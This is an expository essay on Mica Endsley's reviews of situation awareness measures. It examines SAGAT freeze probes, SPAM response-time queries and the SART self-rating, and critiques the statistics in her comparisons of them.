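# Mica Endsley's meta-analyses of situation awareness measures

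## Situation awareness and how it is measured

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is going on in a task that keeps changing, such as flying an aircraft, directing air traffic or running a nuclear power plant. Aircrew introduced the term to describe a problem they had with advanced cockpits, and psychologists later adopted it. Most psychologists now use Mica Endsley's definition, which divides SA into three levels: perceiving what matters in the situation (Level 1), understanding it (Level 2) and projecting what will happen next (Level 3).

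Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, illustrate the levels with an air traffic controller who has to keep aircraft from colliding. If the screen shows two aircraft, Flight 12 and Flight 47, the controller at Level 1 sees both and reads their positions and altitudes. At Level 2, the controller understands where each pilot intends to go and that a storm ahead will push Flight 47 off its planned route. At Level 3, the controller works out that Flight 47's new course will cross Flight 12's in a few minutes at the same altitude. Errors at one level carry into the levels above, so a controller who has misread an altitude can reason perfectly and still miss the conflict. Good SA means knowing what the goal requires, not everything about the aircraft, so the controller doesn't need to know the colour of Flight 47's tail.

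Endsley, an engineer who heads the consultancy SA Technologies and was once chief scientist of the US Air Force, devised the best-known test of SA and presented it in a conference paper, *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (1988). She later published two reviews of the research on measurement. In *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2020), she found that people's ratings of their own SA diverge from what they know. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), she compared SAGAT with its rival SPAM, and researchers still dispute the merits of the two. *Human Factors* published this second review online in September 2019 and in print in February 2021, so its critics Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues call it "Endsley (2019)" in *Statistical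 Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020).

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies to estimate an overall effect. Those results are often correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (a perfect linear relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect linear relation in which both rise together).

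*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, lists 38 instruments. Endsley's two papers focus mainly on SAGAT, SPAM and a self-rating called SART.

### Where the questions come from

SAGAT and SPAM are query-based measures, in which an experimenter asks factual questions about the situation and checks the answers against the truth. Endsley's method for choosing which facts to ask about is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews people who know the job and lists their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information a person needs to make each decision.

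One of a controller's goals is to keep aircraft apart, and one decision is whether to turn Flight 47 away from another aircraft. To decide, the controller must know the altitude, heading and speed of both aircraft (Level 1), understand whether each pilot is following the expected route (Level 2), and estimate how close the two will come (Level 3). Testers then turn each requirement into a question. Endsley and Mark Rodgers did this kind of analysis for en route air traffic control in 1994. The analysis is slow, and one done for controllers is of no use for anaesthetists, which is a large part of why testers so often use general-purpose rating scales instead.

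### SAGAT

*Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) collects the papers of a conference on the subject, including a chapter in which Endsley explains how to run SAGAT. Participants practise first, and three to five trial stops are usually enough. During the test, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The participant answers a random selection of the queries from memory, guessing where unsure. After a fixed time, typically no more than two minutes, the simulation resumes from where it stopped. Endsley advised against any freeze in the first three to five minutes, because people need time to build up an understanding of the situation, and against two freezes within a minute of each other.

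Freezes are timed randomly so that participants cannot prepare for them. In earlier studies, when experimenters tied freezes to particular events, participants worked out the pattern. Participants can also prepare if the queries are predictable. If a researcher testing a new weather display asks only about weather, participants will start watching the weather, and their SA may seem better only because they have shifted attention from other things. Endsley therefore wanted the queries at every freeze to draw on the full range of SA requirements, even when the researcher cares about only one.

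The experimenter scores the answers by comparing them with the simulator's log. For some Level 2 and Level 3 queries, the log doesn't contain the right answer, so an expert who can see everything supplies it. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band, such as within 10 miles per hour of the true groundspeed in Endsley's example. A blank answer counts as wrong. The experimenter then calculates the percentage of correct answers to each query in each condition of the experiment. A display might score 90 percent on altitudes and 55 percent on future conflicts, for example. Endsley had found that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design were adequate when the same people tried every design.

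This kind of scoring does not distinguish people who notice changes from people who report changes everywhere. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø addressed this problem in a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, which they describe in the same proceedings. They asked operators questions such as whether the water level in a vessel had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and counted false alarms as well as hits.

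The common complaint about SAGAT is that stopping the task may change performance or workload, an effect of measurement that researchers call intrusiveness. Endsley tested for it by having six former fighter pilots fly a total of 90 simulated air-combat trials. She told them that no freeze would come in a third of the trials and that one might come in the rest, and half of those remaining trials were stopped for two minutes. The number of aircraft the pilots shot down hardly varied. They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .861 for kills and p = .223 for losses, where p is the chance of a difference at least that large if freezes had no effect).

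Endsley took this as evidence that freezes do no harm, but it is fairly weak evidence. There were only six pilots, and the analysis treated the 90 trials as if each had a different pilot. Differences in skill between the pilots were therefore counted as random variation, which tends to hide a real effect.

### SPAM

Francis Durso and colleagues devised the Situation Present Assessment Method in the 1990s, on the idea that a competent operator doesn't need to memorise information that is always on the screen. For a controller, knowing where to find an aircraft's altitude may be just as good as remembering it, but a test that blanks the screen doesn't measure that knowledge.

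In SPAM, the task continues and the displays stay visible. The controller gets a prompt asking whether they are ready for a question, and accepts when the work allows. The experimenter then asks the question and times the answer. The delay between prompt and acceptance is a rough index of workload, the mental demand of the task. The time from question to correct answer is the main SA score. Controllers who already know the answer respond immediately, those who know where to look take a little longer, and those who have to search or work it out take longer still. Experimenters also record accuracy, but people with the displays in front of them get most questions right, so response time provides most of the information. Some researchers skip the prompt and just ask the question, which is then called a real-time probe.

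### SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique contains no factual questions. R. M. Taylor developed it at Farnborough, the British defence research centre, by having aircrew describe tactical flight situations and drawing out the terms in which they compared them. Ten terms emerged, in three groups:

- *Demand* on attention: how complex, variable and unstable the situation is.
- *Supply* of attention: how alert the person is, how hard they concentrate, how they divide their attention and how much capacity they have to spare.
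- *Understanding*: how much information they have, how good it is and how familiar the situation feels.

After the task the person rates all ten, or just the three headings, usually from 1 to 7. The researcher averages the ratings within each group and combines them:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

With three ratings from 1 to 7, scores can run from −5 to 13. Taylor reasoned that understanding is the core of SA and that attention keeps it up to date. The score goes up when supply exceeds demand, because the person has attention to spare for following changes, and goes down when demand exceeds supply.

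Endsley objected that this mixes SA with workload, which researchers usually measure separately, often with the NASA Task Load Index rating scale. Taylor replied, in his chapter of Garland and Endsley, that the alternative was circular because it defined SA narrowly as knowledge and then admitted only evidence that fit the definition. He has a point about definitions, and aircrew did include attention in their own account of SA. But mixing the two creates a practical problem. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that SA fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. That finding is meaningful only if the SA measure excludes workload. If a researcher used SART, part of the relation would come from the subtraction in its formula, regardless of what the operators knew.

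### One controller, three scores

An invented case shows how far the three measures can part. The controller has seen Flight 12 and Flight 47 and read both altitudes, but has not noticed that their courses will cross. Nothing feels wrong. After the session the controller rates understanding 6, demand 3 and supply 5:

SART = 6 − (3 − 5) = 8

Now run the session again with less traffic in the rest of the sector. The same two aircraft converge and the controller misses them again, but the work is easier, and the demand rating drops to 1:

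SART = 6 − (1 − 5) = 10

The score has gone up by two points, and the controller knows nothing more than before.

Under SAGAT, the screen goes blank before the aircraft meet. The controller gives both altitudes correctly but answers "none" when asked which aircraft will come too close if they hold their present courses. In both the busy and the quiet session, the experimenter marks two answers right and the Level 3 answer wrong. A single wrong answer might be bad luck, so the method needs dozens of answers.

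Under SPAM the controller accepts the prompt after two seconds and hears the question "Will Flight 12 and Flight 47 conflict?" The screen is still visible, so the controller finds the two aircraft, follows their courses and says "yes" after nine seconds. A colleague who had already spotted the conflict would have needed perhaps three. SPAM therefore records a correct answer and a slow time. Only the slow time indicates that the controller had missed the conflict, and the controller has become aware of it by answering the question.

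### Why ask for facts

Endsley argues for queries largely because the other methods do not fully measure what people know. Eye tracking can show that the controller looked at Flight 47, but not whether the controller registered its altitude or how they interpreted it. Asking people to think aloud has a similar limit, since they voice only some of what they know. Both methods are good for studying how people seek knowledge, but Endsley defines SA as the knowledge they end up with.

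Performance is an even less direct measure of situation awareness, because a person can be aware of a problem and not act on it. Amy Pritchett, John Hansman and Eric Johnson give an example in the 1995 proceedings, from a flight simulator study in which airline crews could overhear radio calls to other aircraft. In one scenario, the calls suggested that another aircraft was still on the runway where the crew was about to land. The obvious response was to abandon the landing, but the pilots often queried the controller or each other instead. Counting only abandoned landings would have misclassified those crews as unaware, even though they had noticed enough to ask.

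Pritchett and her co-authors concluded instead that a test of knowledge cannot show whether crews will do the right thing, which is what someone about to put a system into service wants to know. This seems right, but it supports measuring performance as well as SA, not inferring SA from performance. That inference also risks circular reasoning, because the controller's error is blamed on poor SA when the error itself is the evidence of poor SA.

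Self-ratings have a simpler problem, which is that people cannot report what they do not know they are missing. The controller in the example rated understanding at 6 in good faith, having not noticed the conflict and so having no reason to give a lower score. Green and colleagues point out that experience does not reliably prevent this, because experts see what they expect to see and can overlook an aircraft whose type does not match the one on their paperwork. They still regard self-ratings as useful for finding out how people perceive their own SA, which is different from how accurate it is.

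This argument establishes what kind of evidence bears on knowledge, but it doesn't prove that SAGAT or SPAM works. A person's answers during a freeze might depend on memory as much as on SA, and only experiments can determine whether they do. An early study of automation illustrates why the kind of evidence matters.

Endsley and Esin Kiris reported the experiment in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge, and kept different amounts of control in different conditions. When the program failed and they had to decide for themselves, those who had been relying on automation took longer. Decision times alone could not show whether they had lost the skill, stopped paying attention or lost track of the situation. The queries helped narrow the possible explanations. Participants had poorer Level 2 SA under full automation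 than under partial automation or none, meaning they understood less of what was happening, and low SA was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching a machine do it.

SART might well have given the opposite result. Automation reduces people's workload, and each point taken off the demand rating adds a point to the SART score. Taylor himself acknowledged that the formula might need revising for very low workload, where boredom and complacency set in and SA gets worse.

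## Studies comparing self-ratings with factual queries

In her 2020 review, Endsley examined whether people who rate their SA highly also know more about the situation. She collected studies that used both self-ratings and factual queries, usually SAGAT or SPAM, and checked whether the scores correlated. Most of the studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and the queries, though some found moderate ones. Endsley concluded that objective and subjective SA diverge, which she attributed to the low validity of SART.

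Laura Moens and colleagues later examined fourteen reviews for *Measuring Situation Awareness*. All the evidence they found on the validity of self-ratings came from Endsley's review. They summarise her comparisons as follows:

| Scale | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SART | SAGAT, SPAM | Mostly no significant correlation, moderate in some studies |
| CARS and MARS | Factual queries | Mixed |
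| LETSSA | SAGAT | Positive in one train-driving simulation |
| QUASA | SAGAT, CARS | Positive with both in one study |
| QUASA accuracy | SART | Negative in one study |
| QUASA confidence | SART | Positive in the same study |
| SABARS | SAGAT | Positive in one study of 14 infantry participants |

The Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS) and the Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS), a related scale for infantry missions, are self-ratings based on Endsley's three levels. Neither uses SART's formula, so their mixed results suggest that the formula isn't the whole problem. LETSSA is a self-rating for tasks in which little happens. QUASA combines factual queries with a rating of how sure the person is of each answer.

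Unlike self-ratings, SABARS has an observer judge SA from what the person does. Its agreement with SAGAT might mean that an observer can see gaps in knowledge that the person can't. But with 14 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and significant correlations in studies this small usually overestimate the true relation.

### What a count of significant results can show

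The strength of Endsley's finding depends on how the study results are combined. Averaging the correlations, with more weight given to larger studies, produces an estimate with a margin of error. Another method is to count the studies that reached statistical significance. Moens and colleagues describe the SART result as a count and give no average. Such a count can't establish that two measures are unrelated, because many SA studies are small and may miss a real correlation.

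Suppose the true correlation between SART and SAGAT is 0.3. In a study of 20 people, the observed correlation must exceed 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the chance of that is only about one in four. Ten such studies would typically produce two or three significant correlations. Averaging all ten results would give an estimate near 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.43, which would indicate that the measures are related. Someone who only counted the significant results would instead conclude that the measures usually diverge. A single study would need about 85 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation.

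Mostly null results with a few moderate correlations are about what a weak positive relation would produce. If there were no relation, only one study in twenty should find a significant correlation, and half of those correlations should be negative.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon et al. compared freeze probes, a post-trial rating and an interview-based method. They found no significant correlation among the three and inferred that the methods were measuring different things. They may be right, but the lack of significant correlations alone doesn't show it.

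Noise in the measures also lowers correlations. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). If SAGAT had a reliability of 0.5 and SART 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.3. These values are invented, but the one for SAGAT is not far-fetched. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, an index of how well the items in a test agree with one another, ranged from .373 to .723 for SAGAT. Alpha is probably too harsh on SAGAT, since a controller can know an aircraft's altitude and miss its heading without either query being a bad one. For SART, the fourteen reviews contained no reliability figures at all.

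The rule for scoring queries can affect whether a correlation is statistically significant. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), an experiment with augmented-reality displays, labelled people's SA in 60 trials as good or poor based on their answers to queries. SART scores correlated with the labels at r = .26 (p = .04). If a slightly different rule had relabelled a few trials and lowered the correlation to .25, the result would not have been significant at the 5 percent level. A review that counted significant results would then have classified the measures as unrelated instead of related, though the two estimates are almost identical. The p-value of .04 is also too low, because it treats the trials as independent when differences between users accounted for about half of the variance in the labels.

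Endsley's practical conclusion that SART can't substitute for queries holds even if "unrelated" is too strong a word for the two measures. With a correlation of 0.3, the person with the higher SART score in a pair also has the higher SAGAT score only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Confidence

Endsley explains the divergence by saying that self-ratings reflect how confident people are and how hard they are working. The QUASA study provides the most direct evidence about confidence because the same answers are scored for both accuracy and confidence. SART ratings rose with confidence and fell with accuracy, so the people who felt sure tended to be wrong more often. This is one study, and its negative relation between SART and accuracy is more extreme than most others found.

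Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, had 16 fighter pilots fly a simulated air combat mission with SAGAT queries and asked how confident they were in their answers. They measured overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence. The pilots were least accurate and most overconfident on Level 3 queries, which required them to predict what would happen next.

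This fits Endsley's account, and the problem occurs at the level of SA where mistakes are hardest to notice. A pilot who misreads an altitude can check it again, but one who makes a wrong prediction can't tell it is wrong until events contradict it. However, the low accuracy and the high overconfidence are partly the same finding. If pilots were 80 percent confident about everything, and got 75 percent of the perception queries right but only 50 percent of the predictions, their overconfidence would rise from 5 points to 30 with no change in confidence. The pilots did not lower their confidence enough when the questions got harder, a pattern psychologists find across many kinds of judgement and call the hard–easy effect.

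Self-ratings can also be overconfident yet correlate with actual knowledge. If every pilot overrated their knowledge by exactly 20 points, the ratings would still rank the pilots perfectly. Someone could use them to choose the best-informed pilot, but not to decide whether any of the pilots knew enough to fly safely.

*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* measured the SAGAT scores and confidence of 40 triage nurses. Only four (10 percent) achieved a "good" score, which required full marks on all four parts of the test, while half said they were very or extremely confident. This comparison sets a strict standard for knowledge against a loose one for confidence, since a nurse could get three parts out of four right and still fall short of "good". The totals also don't show whether the four nurses with good scores were among the confident ones, so they can't establish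 whether confidence and scores were correlated. The nurses did best on projection, with 67.5 percent correct against about half for perception, so the pilots' weakness at prediction doesn't hold for every job or every set of queries.

### Workload

SART's formula includes workload, the other half of Endsley's explanation. Braarud's *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)* (2021) examined SART and NASA-TLX together in cognitively complex work with machines. Green and colleagues cite the study for the criticism that SART largely measures workload.

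Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, can show where the overlap lies. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a factor analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators. Demand and supply fell into the same group as the NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, while understanding formed its own group.

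The workload criticism applies to two of SART's three parts. A researcher could drop those two and keep only the understanding ratings, which would remove much of workload's effect on the score. The score would then reflect only a person's opinion of how well they understood the situation, so the confidence problem would remain.

The effect of workload on the SART score is hard to predict because the formula subtracts demand from supply, and both reflect workload. If a harder task raises demand and supply by two points each, the score doesn't change. If demand rises more than supply, the score falls, and if people become more alert and supply rises more, the score rises. Moens and colleagues mention studies in which SART correlated positively with NASA-TLX, so people who reported more workload also reported better SA. Wang and colleagues found the reverse. Their 18 participants monitored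 a simulated autonomous car and a simulated autonomous drone, with other vehicles approaching from up to 8 positions around the car or 14 around the drone. The drone produced higher workload and lower SART scores, because demand rose and understanding fell while supply stayed about the same.

Workload also affects what people actually know, as Endsley and colleagues found with operators of unmanned vehicles. In such a task, SART scores should rise and fall with SAGAT scores to some extent because high demand lowers both, even if people have no insight into their own knowledge. With automation like Endsley and Kiris's expert system, SART may instead rise as SAGAT falls. The correlation between the two should therefore vary from task to task and could change sign. This may explain some of the scatter in Endsley's results, and a single average across all tasks would hide this variation.

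Wang and colleagues' experiment also shows the limits of relying on SART alone. In some trials they switched off the screens and gave participants only a vest that vibrated to show where hazards were. SART scores were higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, and workload was no higher. Wang and colleagues concluded that the vest improved awareness. It may have, since it pointed directly at the hazards, but people who feel a few clear signals and see nothing else also have less to feel unsure about. Either explanation could account for the higher SART scores. After each trial, participants reported the hazards they had perceived. Scoring those reports against the simulation would be a much better test of what they knew.

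### Knowing how it turned out

People usually rate their SA after the task, when they may already know how it went. A controller whose aircraft all landed safely will tend to assume they understood the traffic, even if they were lucky. Moens and colleagues describe this bias too. It can also lead someone who was well informed but did badly to rate their SA too low.

This makes it harder to interpret a recent experiment in which the two kinds of measure agreed. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 31 people to help a swarm of 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots searched on their own, sharing information with their neighbours. The participants received messages about hazards that the robots couldn't detect, marked the dangerous areas on a tablet and swiped to push robots in a chosen direction. The experimenters paused the task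 for SAGAT queries and gave the SART questionnaire at the end. SAGAT scores correlated with SART scores and with performance, which was based mainly on how close the robots got to the target.

Participants may have had a fair sense of what they knew. Alternatively, those who knew more may have guided the robots better, seen the robots do well and rated themselves accordingly. A partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among people with the same value on a third, could separate these possibilities. Say SAGAT and SART correlate at 0.4, SAGAT and performance at 0.5, and SART and performance at 0.6. Then the correlation between SAGAT and SART at equal performance is

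(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.14

With these invented numbers, most of the apparent self-knowledge would come from participants seeing their results. Collecting the ratings before they saw those results would be an even cleaner test.

Feedback may also make people's ratings more accurate. *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence* (2019) compared objective and subjective SA in a demanding air traffic control simulation. Participants were less overconfident than people in earlier studies with simpler laboratory tasks, and the researchers suggested that frequent feedback on performance had kept them realistic. This evidence is only suggestive because the studies used different tasks. The explanation also holds only if results depend on what the person knows. Wattearachchi's robots can find the target without help, so someone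 supervising a system like that could watch it succeed and learn nothing about the gaps in their own knowledge.

### Perceived knowledge as a quantity of its own

Endsley treats the divergence as a defect in self-ratings. Other researchers distinguish what people know from what they think they know, and consider both worth measuring. On that view, a low correlation does not discredit self-ratings, because a self-rating that always matched SAGAT would add no information.

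In *Skilled and Unaware*, Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) studied 72 three-person teams in an emergency management simulation. They measured actual knowledge with SAGAT, perceived knowledge with MARS, and, separately, each team's confidence that it could do the task. The three measures interacted in predicting performance. Confidence in the task strengthened the link between actual knowledge and performance when a team thought its awareness was poor, and weakened that link when the team thought its awareness was good.

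Hamilton and colleagues attribute the result to motivation: a team that feels both capable and fully informed has less reason to keep checking, and makes less use of what it knows, than a team that believes it can succeed but suspects it is missing something. Their design also separates feeling informed from feeling capable, whereas Endsley's word "confidence" can cover both. But an interaction among three variables is hard to estimate precisely with 72 teams, and a result this complex needs replication before anyone bases training on it. It also doesn't support using MARS in place of SAGAT, because researchers can detect the effect of perceived knowledge only if they measure actual knowledge too.

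Green and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Defense Analyses and advise on testing military systems, take a similar position. They write that neither objective nor subjective measures are higher quality, because each captures different information. Yet they warn testers against relying on surveys when SA is a critical part of the system, and they consider the surveys that make up most current SA testing inadequate. These positions are compatible, because a survey can measure what operators believe well and still be the wrong way to test whether a new display keeps them informed.

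For systems meant to improve SA, such as most command and control systems, they advise testers to use objective measures and compare operators using the new system with operators using the old one. For systems that might affect SA but weren't designed to improve it, they think established self-ratings may be enough. This saves a lot of work. Queries need a task analysis, and because they interrupt the mission, testers would have to run them in a simulator or a separate short exercise.

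The second half of that advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence on self-ratings. A system designed without SA in mind is the kind that might reduce it without anyone noticing. If it does so by taking over work, operators could even report an improvement in a survey. Testers could at least give operators a few factual queries in a simulator before deciding that a survey is enough.

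## Experiments comparing SAGAT with SPAM

Endsley's 2021 review compared two ways of asking factual queries about situation awareness. SAGAT stops the task and hides the displays, while SPAM does neither. Her search produced 243 papers. She posted the review's appendices online in December 2019 so that others could check her work.

Her main criterion was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference between conditions that should differ in SA, such as two displays or two levels of expertise. A study scored 1 if the difference was significant at p < .05, 0.5 if p was between .05 and .10, and 0 otherwise. Ten studies with six scores of 1, two of 0.5 and two of 0 would give a sensitivity of 70 percent.

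Endsley did not pool effect sizes because the studies manipulated such different things. A new cockpit display and ten years of experience need not change SA by the same amount, so an average of the two would not be very informative about the test. That's a fair point, but counting significant results doesn't avoid the problem, because the count, as with the self-rating studies, depends on the size of the real differences and the number of participants as well as on the measure.

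### From 85.5 to 94 percent

| Measure | Studies | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT, all studies | 152 | 85.5% |
| SAGAT with freezes, scored by query or SA level | 68 | 90% |
| The same, without four small-sample studies | 64 | 94% |
| SPAM | 11 | 64% |
| Real-time probes | 15 | 73% |
| SPAM and real-time probes together | 26 | 69.2% |

Many of the 152 SAGAT studies did not follow Endsley's instructions. Some asked the queries only at the end of a trial, some used only one or two freezes, and some combined all the answers into a single score, which can hide a gain in one kind of knowledge behind a loss in another. Endsley therefore calculated a separate figure for the 68 studies that used freezes and analysed the answers by query or by level. She then removed four with small samples.

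I calculate from Endsley's percentages that the 84 studies outside the group of 68 scored about 82 percent. A gap of eight points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, so the figures are only weak evidence that following the procedure improves sensitivity. The four small studies together scored about one point. Excluding small studies is reasonable if the reviewer does it regardless of their results. If Endsley checked sample sizes only where SAGAT had failed, excluding the small studies could only raise the figure.

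Scoring by query also gives SAGAT more chances to show a significant difference. With 15 independent queries, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 54 percent even if the conditions don't differ. A typical SPAM study tests only one average response time and one accuracy score. This matters more if Endsley counted a study as a success when only one of its queries showed a difference.

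Endsley limited only SAGAT's figure to the best-run studies. Eleven SPAM studies would have left little room to do the same, but SAGAT's 94 percent is therefore being compared with a 64 percent that includes SPAM studies of any quality.

Endsley reported a z of 14.88 for the difference between SAGAT and SPAM. (A z is a difference divided by its standard error, and anything beyond about 2 is significant at the 5 percent level.) The usual test for two proportions, applied to 94 percent of 64 SAGAT studies and 64 percent of 11 SPAM studies, gives a z of about 3. Even if every SAGAT study had succeeded and every SPAM study had failed, z would be only 8.7, or 12.8 with all 152 SAGAT studies. The reported figure must come from a different calculation or a mistake.

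A z of 3 is still significant, but it slightly overstates the evidence because one group has only 11 studies. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = .014 if the scores represent 60 successes out of 64 for SAGAT and 7 out of 11 for SPAM. Treating both measures alike gives 85.5 percent for SAGAT and 64 percent for SPAM, which lowers z to 1.9 (p = .06). Counting the real-time probes with SPAM gives a z of about 2.1 (p = .04). SAGAT probably did detect differences more often in these studies, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for SPAM's sensitivity runs from roughly 35 to 85 percent.

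### Studies that used both measures

Comparing different sets of studies can also mislead because researchers who chose SPAM may have been studying smaller differences. Six studies avoid this problem by using both kinds of measure on the same task. Two favoured SAGAT, three favoured SPAM or probes, and one had mixed results.

Six studies are too few to establish that SPAM is better than SAGAT, or even that the two are equal. But their results fit poorly with detection rates of 94 percent for SAGAT and 64 percent for SPAM. If those rates were correct, and the measures succeeded or failed independently, SAGAT alone would detect a difference about nine times as often as SPAM alone. The chance that at least three of five decisive comparisons would favour SPAM would then be about 1 percent, or about 9 percent if SAGAT's rate were 85.5 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because they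 assume that "favoured" means one measure found a difference the other missed.

Endsley attributes poor results for SAGAT mainly to how researchers ran it, which is plausible for at least some comparisons. In one air traffic control experiment, 21 novices answered SPAM and SAGAT queries on different days, but the experimenters asked all fifteen SAGAT queries at the end of a 20-minute session instead of during freezes. Participants answered only 35 percent of them correctly. Such low scores make it harder to distinguish participants who know a little from those who know nothing, and what participants knew about the last few moments may not represent what they knew during the rest of the session.

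She also offers an explanation for SPAM's successes. If response times partly measure workload, a difference in workload between two conditions could look like a difference in SA. Both of her explanations may be right, but a reviewer should apply them to every study, because poor administration can also make SPAM fail and a SAGAT study can succeed for reasons unrelated to SA.

### Intrusiveness

Endsley reviewed 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harms performance, and none found that it did. Of 15 studies of SPAM and real-time probes, 6 found a negative effect on performance or workload.

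At face value, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .02 by Fisher's exact test). However, four of the six negative studies came from overlapping groups of authors, who may have used similar tasks and procedures. If those four are counted as one, the comparison becomes 3 negative studies out of 12 against 0 out of 11, and p rises to about .2. Even though 11 studies found no significant effect, freezes could still cause detectable harm in up to about a quarter of such studies.

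Besides comparing trials with and without freezes, Endsley varied the number and length of the freezes. She stopped simulations one to three times, for 30 to 120 seconds at a time, and found no significant effect on performance. This is a better design than only comparing trials with and without freezes, because if freezes disrupt people, three long ones should disrupt them more than one short one. It still can't rule out a small effect unless the experiment was large enough to detect one.

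*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) looks more closely at how SPAM's questions interfere with the task. The researchers gave 50 psychology students a simulated sector with five built-in conflicts. Every two minutes, four of the five groups received a phone call with three yes-or-no questions, which covered perception, comprehension, projection or a mixture, depending on the group. The fifth group received no calls and had the fewest conflicts. The group asked about projection took longest to answer and had the most conflicts. The harm therefore depends on the type of question, because working out where aircraft will be in four minutes takes attention away from keeping them apart now.

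The students had no experience of air traffic control, so the study doesn't show how much the calls would have disturbed professionals. It cites other experiments, which took expertise or automation into account and found no interference. It argues that the interference is small enough to support using SPAM.

The experiment with 21 novices also found worse performance with SPAM. Aircraft waited a total of 3,545 seconds for participants to accept them into the sector in the SPAM sessions, compared with 2,491 seconds in the SAGAT sessions. But participants answered the SAGAT questions after those sessions ended, so the result is evidence that SPAM interferes with performance but doesn't show whether freezes do.

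Other reviews disagree about SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* attributes this partly to different meanings of "intrusive". Some reviewers ask whether performance or workload changed, while others ask whether the method disturbs SA or can interrupt real work safely. Even if freezes are harmless in a simulator, they are not possible in a busy control room. One construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT.

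### Memory

Critics object that blanking the displays makes SAGAT a test of memory rather than awareness, because controllers lose marks for not memorising what the screen always shows.

Endsley replies that if SAGAT mainly tested memory, people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) should score higher. Her review found no support for this relation. She also suggests that SPAM itself depends on memory when it includes questions about past events. Moens and colleagues point out that she offers no empirical evidence for this.

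Even a correlation with working memory wouldn't prove the critics right, because people with better working memory may really have better SA. Predicting a conflict requires a controller to keep several aircraft in mind. The *Reactivity Effects* study cites earlier work by Gutzwiller and Clegg that linked working memory to projection in particular.

The lack of a correlation doesn't fully answer the objection either. Controllers of every memory capacity might leave routine altitudes on the screen instead of memorising them. They would all lose marks on those queries, and their scores would not correlate with capacity. The remaining disagreement is about what should count as awareness. Knowing where to find an altitude may be enough for someone who can always look, but not for someone who has to notice that two altitudes match while looking at something else. Researchers can reduce the problem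 by asking less about numbers on the display and more about relations and consequences, such as which aircraft will conflict.

### Waiting for a quiet moment

SPAM's "ready" prompt limits interference with the task by letting people postpone a question. Endsley objects that this biases the sample, because people accept questions when they are less busy. SPAM therefore misses some of the hardest moments, when SA may be worst.

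*The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* shows how long the delay can be. In two experiments on tracking vessels from a submarine, students accepted SPAM queries after 2.18 seconds on average. Expert submariners, using a real submarine combat system, took 20 seconds. The researchers acknowledged that this was a problem for using SPAM in submarine control rooms.

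Twenty seconds also matters in air traffic control, where the minimum horizontal separation in much en route airspace is five nautical miles. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, close by more than that in twenty seconds. A controller could resolve the conflict before hearing the question about it, and then answer quickly and correctly.

Endsley counted the submarine study among the negative results for SPAM, but the experts who took longer to accept queries compiled more accurate tactical pictures. Slow acceptance therefore does not by itself show that SPAM harmed performance. These experts may have been better at putting the main task first. This also complicates the usual reading of the delay as a measure of workload, because operators can delay a query either because they are overloaded or because they are prioritizing the main task.

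Real-time probes omit the SPAM prompt that lets people choose when to take a question, but the response time then includes any delay while the person finishes something else. SAGAT freezes the simulation at random, so it samples busy and quiet periods alike. This is probably the strongest practical argument for using it in a simulator.

### Workload

Endsley bases her claim that SPAM partly measures workload on correlations between SPAM scores and workload. The claim is plausible because busy people respond slowly even when they know the answer. Students in the *Reactivity Effects* study took longer to answer when they rated their workload higher, although SPAM is supposed to measure workload by the delay before the question.

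But people also know less when they are overloaded, as Endsley and colleagues found in their experiment on unmanned vehicles. An accurate measure of SA should therefore have correlated with workload in that task. The same correlation in a SPAM study could come from slower responding, a loss of SA, or both.

The relation between SA and workload also varied from person to person. For half of the participants, SA correlated with only one of two workload measures (their own ratings or performance on a secondary task), and for 30 percent it correlated with neither. Researchers therefore can't remove workload from SPAM scores by applying the same correction to everyone.

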